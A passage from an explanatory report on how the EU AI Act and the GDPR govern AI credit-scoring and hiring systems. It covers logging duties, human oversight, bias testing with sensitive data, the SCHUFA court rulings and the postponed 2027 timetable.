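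The main objection is that unequal results don't prove unfair treatment. If fewer applicants from one group have the required licence, a fair tool will select fewer of them. An employer that fears a lawsuit may find it cheaper to adjust the tool until the rates match than to prove that every criterion is necessary, and that could mean treating individuals differently because of their race. The risk is real, since several models in earlier sections favoured Black and female candidates, possibly because their developers overcorrected.

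xAI made a constitutional objection to Colorado's first law. It argued that forcing AI systems to avoid "differential treatment or impact" compels speech and imposes the state's ideology on private companies. The state replaced the law before the court ruled on this. The argument seems more plausible for a chatbot's answers to political questions than for a decision to reject a job applicant.

*Null Compliance* also points out a practical problem: if a published audit can become evidence against an employer, the employer's safest course is not to audit. Connecticut's approach reduces this problem by letting courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias.

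Counterfactual tests can settle part of the dispute because they rule out differences in qualifications as the explanation. The harder cases involve preferences that may be relevant to the job, such as favoring graduates of certain colleges. Outcome-based liability would require the employer to show that those graduates do the job better, which it could check by comparing the performance of people it has already hired.

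## European rules on logs, monitoring, human oversight and bias testing

The EU's AI Act has rules on all four safeguards, whereas New York City's law requires only a bias audit. The Act entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026, days before most of its rules for AI decision systems were due to apply, the EU postponed them until at least December 2027.

The postponed rules cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and ranking emergency patients. The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

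A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring product is a deployer. The bank in earlier sections, which rents a language model and writes its own prompt, would probably be both provider and deployer and have both sets of duties.

### Duties of the provider and the deployer

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Springlex, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*), and so must deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*).

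Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A bank that kept them for only six months could delete the log of a January refusal before the applicant complained in September. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that EU financial law already requires. If the system runs on the provider's servers, the bank may not control any logs, so its contract should entitle it to copies.

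Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each refusal before it takes effect, and it sets no minimum time per case. Its strictest human oversight rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

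Providers must also make their systems accurate, robust and secure, and ensure that they "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. A system's accuracy can stay the same while many of its decisions change. Suppose a system judges 850 of the same 1,000 test files correctly in both January and July. As many as 300 decisions could have changed, if it corrected all 150 of its old mistakes and made 150 new ones. A regulator might treat that much instability as a lack of robustness, but Article 15 sets no limit on the share of decisions that can change.

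Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data, some of it from customers, on how the system performs after the sale. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

The main duty on bias, in Article 10, requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The deployer must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. Neither duty clearly requires a test of the finished system with the customer's own prompt. A provider could examine its data carefully and still miss a bias like the one in Karvonen and Marks's tests, which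 appeared only when a page about the employer's culture was added to the prompt.

### Whether anyone has to log the temperature

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article doesn't mention sampling parameters, prompts or model versions, and the AI Act doesn't require a record of the temperature setting.

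The EU AI Act lists compulsory log fields only for remote biometric identification, not for credit or hiring systems. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

A change of temperature might still need a log entry, because it could be a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects whether the system complies with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a provider tests its credit system at temperature zero, and an unplanned update then sets the temperature to 1. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 62% for an applicant, that applicant would go from almost certain approval to a 38% chance of refusal. That could reduce the accuracy the provider declared, so the system should probably log the change.

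If a model has a temperature setting that never changes, the provider can state it once in the technical documentation. Changes to the model version, the prompt and the effort setting can alter the model's preferred answer, so the argument for logging them is at least as strong as it is for temperature. The decision record recommended earlier includes prompts, tool results and effective settings, which goes well beyond the wording of Article 12.

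### What the draft standards add

Technical standards are meant to make these general duties specific. They are voluntary, but once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

An international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, are in preparation. The European standard links the technical work to Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. CEN, the European standards body, expects to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027 and its version of the international one on 14 June 2027. If it meets those dates, providers of credit and hiring systems will have about six months to apply the standards.

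The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains a demanding definition of traceability. The logs must describe how the system was working in enough detail for an authority or the provider to check that it matched the version placed on the market. That check seems to require a record of the model version, and probably of the prompt and settings too.

The same draft links the retention period to the harm a system could cause. If the harm could be irreversible, the logs have to be kept until someone can identify the harm and its cause. A family that lost a house because a bank wrongly refused their mortgage could argue that six months was too short. The "temperature values" in the draft's opening examples of events are sensor readings in degrees Celsius.

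CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, a 2025 draft of the international standard, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including users' requests and the results, unusual inputs, signs of drift or unwanted bias, and human intervention. A log can also include the number of people using the system, which would help explain an answer that changed with server load. However, the provider selects the events according to risk and has to justify its choice in the documentation. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

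Even a finished standard could not legally require providers to log the temperature setting, because they may show compliance with Article 12 in other ways.

### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The new dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
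| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data in bias tests |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on providers' monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

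In practice, the monitoring duty in Article 72 of the Act probably starts in December 2027. The EU didn't postpone the article itself, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the articles that define those don't take effect until then. The Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, three months before providers of credit and hiring systems need it. It had originally planned to make a standard template mandatory.

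A system first sold or used before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption does not apply to systems intended for public authorities. It covers every copy of the same type and model, so a bank could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and have none of these duties if the provider sold the first copy in November 2027 and kept the design the same.

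A conventional scoring model might stay exempt for many years. A system built on a supplier's language model is likely to lose its exemption sooner, because suppliers retire their models and replacing one looks like a significant design change. It is less clear whether a new prompt or a lower effort setting would count as one.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits organisations from using data about people's ethnicity, religion, health and certain other characteristics. This protects people from discrimination but also makes discrimination harder to measure. A bank can't compare approval rates for different ethnic groups if it can't record anyone's ethnicity. (Sex and age are not among these special categories, so tests for those gaps only have to meet the GDPR's ordinary rules.)

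The original AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A bank that buys its system can therefore now use this data to test for bias itself, though the extension doesn't require it to.

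Anyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

1. No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
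6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

Because of the first condition, the bank should normally begin with counterfactual pairs, which use invented names and reveal nobody's ethnicity. It could then argue that these pairs don't show whether creditworthy people from one group are more likely to be refused in practice, because measuring that requires knowing which real applicants belong to the group.

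Read literally, the fourth condition would stop the bank from giving the data to an outside auditor, although New York City requires an independent audit. Under the fifth, the bank may have to collect the data again for each new test. Applicants can also decline to state their ethnicity, and such gaps already weaken many of New York's audits.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

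An organisation can automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The bank can therefore have a loan officer make a real decision on every application, or it can rely on an exception and provide a review on request. The second option is much cheaper. If the bank refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of those refused object, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, its staff would review 15 refusals and leave the other 285 unchecked.

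European data protection authorities have long held that token human involvement doesn't count, so the bank can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency.

A loan applicant who was refused because of a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA asked how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions. On 7 December 2023, the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, only the lender would have to explain the score, and it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

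An organisation cannot easily avoid the ruling by having a person sign off on each decision, because the test is how much the score influences the outcome. Under New York City's rules, by contrast, an employer can avoid an audit by deciding for itself that its recruiters have enough discretion. The Court did not, however, set a percentage for strong reliance. In the case it decided, a poor score almost always led to refusal, but a bank that refused 70% of low scorers would be harder to judge.

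Agreement alone doesn't prove reliance either. The provisional decisions recommended earlier, which officers record before they see the score, would be better evidence.

In February 2025, the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure behind such a decision, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It may be acceptable to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which the bank can find out by rerunning the file with one detail changed, as described earlier.

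The 2026 regulation on AI doesn't amend Article 22. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would turn the article into a list of permitted automated decisions and let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would make automated refusals easier to justify but leave the right to human intervention in place. A bank should check whether the proposal has become law before it designs its process around either version.

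### A bank that buys a credit-scoring system

Suppose that in January 2028 a software company launches a credit-scoring system built on a language model it rents from another company. A European bank buys the system and uses it to recommend whether to approve or refuse credit.

| | The software company, as provider | The bank, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Technical documentation for ten years, and the logs it controls for at least six months | The logs it controls, with its other financial records |
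| Watch | Performance across all its customers, following a written plan | How the system works in the bank, and any sign of risk |
| Approve | Its own declaration that the system complies; tools that let people override the output | The people who oversee the system, with authority to reject its recommendations |
| Test | Accuracy and robustness, and the data sets for bias | The relevance of input data it controls, and the likely effects on people's rights before first use |

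The last entry refers to a fundamental rights impact assessment. Most private companies don't have to do one, but those that use AI for credit scoring do. The bank has to describe how it will use the system, who could suffer harm and how people will oversee it. It can reuse relevant parts of any data protection assessment it already has to do under the GDPR.

The table lists no independent audit. The software company assesses its own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone systems for which the Act involves outside assessors. The table also lists no duty to run the 1,000-pair test for amplification. The bank would have to run it voluntarily or use the contract to require the software company to run it.

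The bank also has to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision, and the maximum fine for breaching most of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Suppose that on 3 March 2028 the model's supplier lowers the default effort setting, and within a week the approval rate falls from 60% to 45%. The software company should detect the fall through its monitoring, but it may not know about the new default. From December 2027 the Act will require it to have a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access it needs, and companies without one will risk a fine. Notice of changed defaults would be a sensible term.

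The bank can satisfy its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, so how closely it has to watch the approval rate depends mostly on those rules. If the bank concludes that the system may be harming applicants' rights, it has to stop using the system, so it needs another way to make decisions. At 200 applications a week and 20 minutes each, manual decisions would take about 67 hours a week, or nearly two full-time loan officers.

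If the bank had built the system itself, it would have to do everything in both columns. A company that supplies a general AI system must help a customer who turns it into a high-risk one, for example by disclosing known weaknesses, unless the company clearly stated beforehand that customers must not use its system that way. Separately, makers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them.

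### Whether the duties are too heavy or too vague

Companies complain that the Act is expensive to follow. In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", which they blamed on late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They postponed the rules and also simplified the paperwork for small and medium-sized companies.

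That diagnosis suggests uncertainty is a large part of the cost. Some duties, such as keeping logs, are cheap in themselves, and a bank can start on them before the standard is finished. The EU could have started with log retention and postponed the rest. Instead, people who apply for loans and jobs must wait another 16 months for all the high-risk protections.

The complaint that the Act is vague is harder to answer, because it requires "appropriate" accuracy and logs of "relevant" events, and doesn't specify how large a gap between groups is unacceptable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15. This vagueness leaves providers unsure whether they comply and may make violations hard for regulators to prove.

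European legislators could have required credit and hiring systems to log a short list of items that suits any model: the version that answered, the full input and output, the settings in effect and the name of the reviewer. They wrote such a list for biometric systems. The usual defence for not doing the same elsewhere is that detailed rules go out of date. This is a good argument against naming particular settings, since a 2024 law that required every system to log its temperature would already be useless for many of the newest models, but it doesn't apply to a list this general.

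Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law puts too much of the responsibility for human oversight on providers. A provider can display a warning about automation bias, but the bank using the system decides how many files a loan officer reviews in an hour and what happens when she disagrees with the software. They also doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty to make people aware of automation bias. Awareness may achieve little, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory model even after a warning.

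Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to give the people who oversee the system real authority and support. Its effect depends on how regulators check compliance. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, warns that many companies will produce an organisation chart as evidence. It recommends keeping better records, including the reviewer's name, what she can decide, when she must intervene and what she did when the system behaved abnormally. A regulator could also ask how many planted errors the bank's reviewers caught, although the Act does not require the bank to count them.
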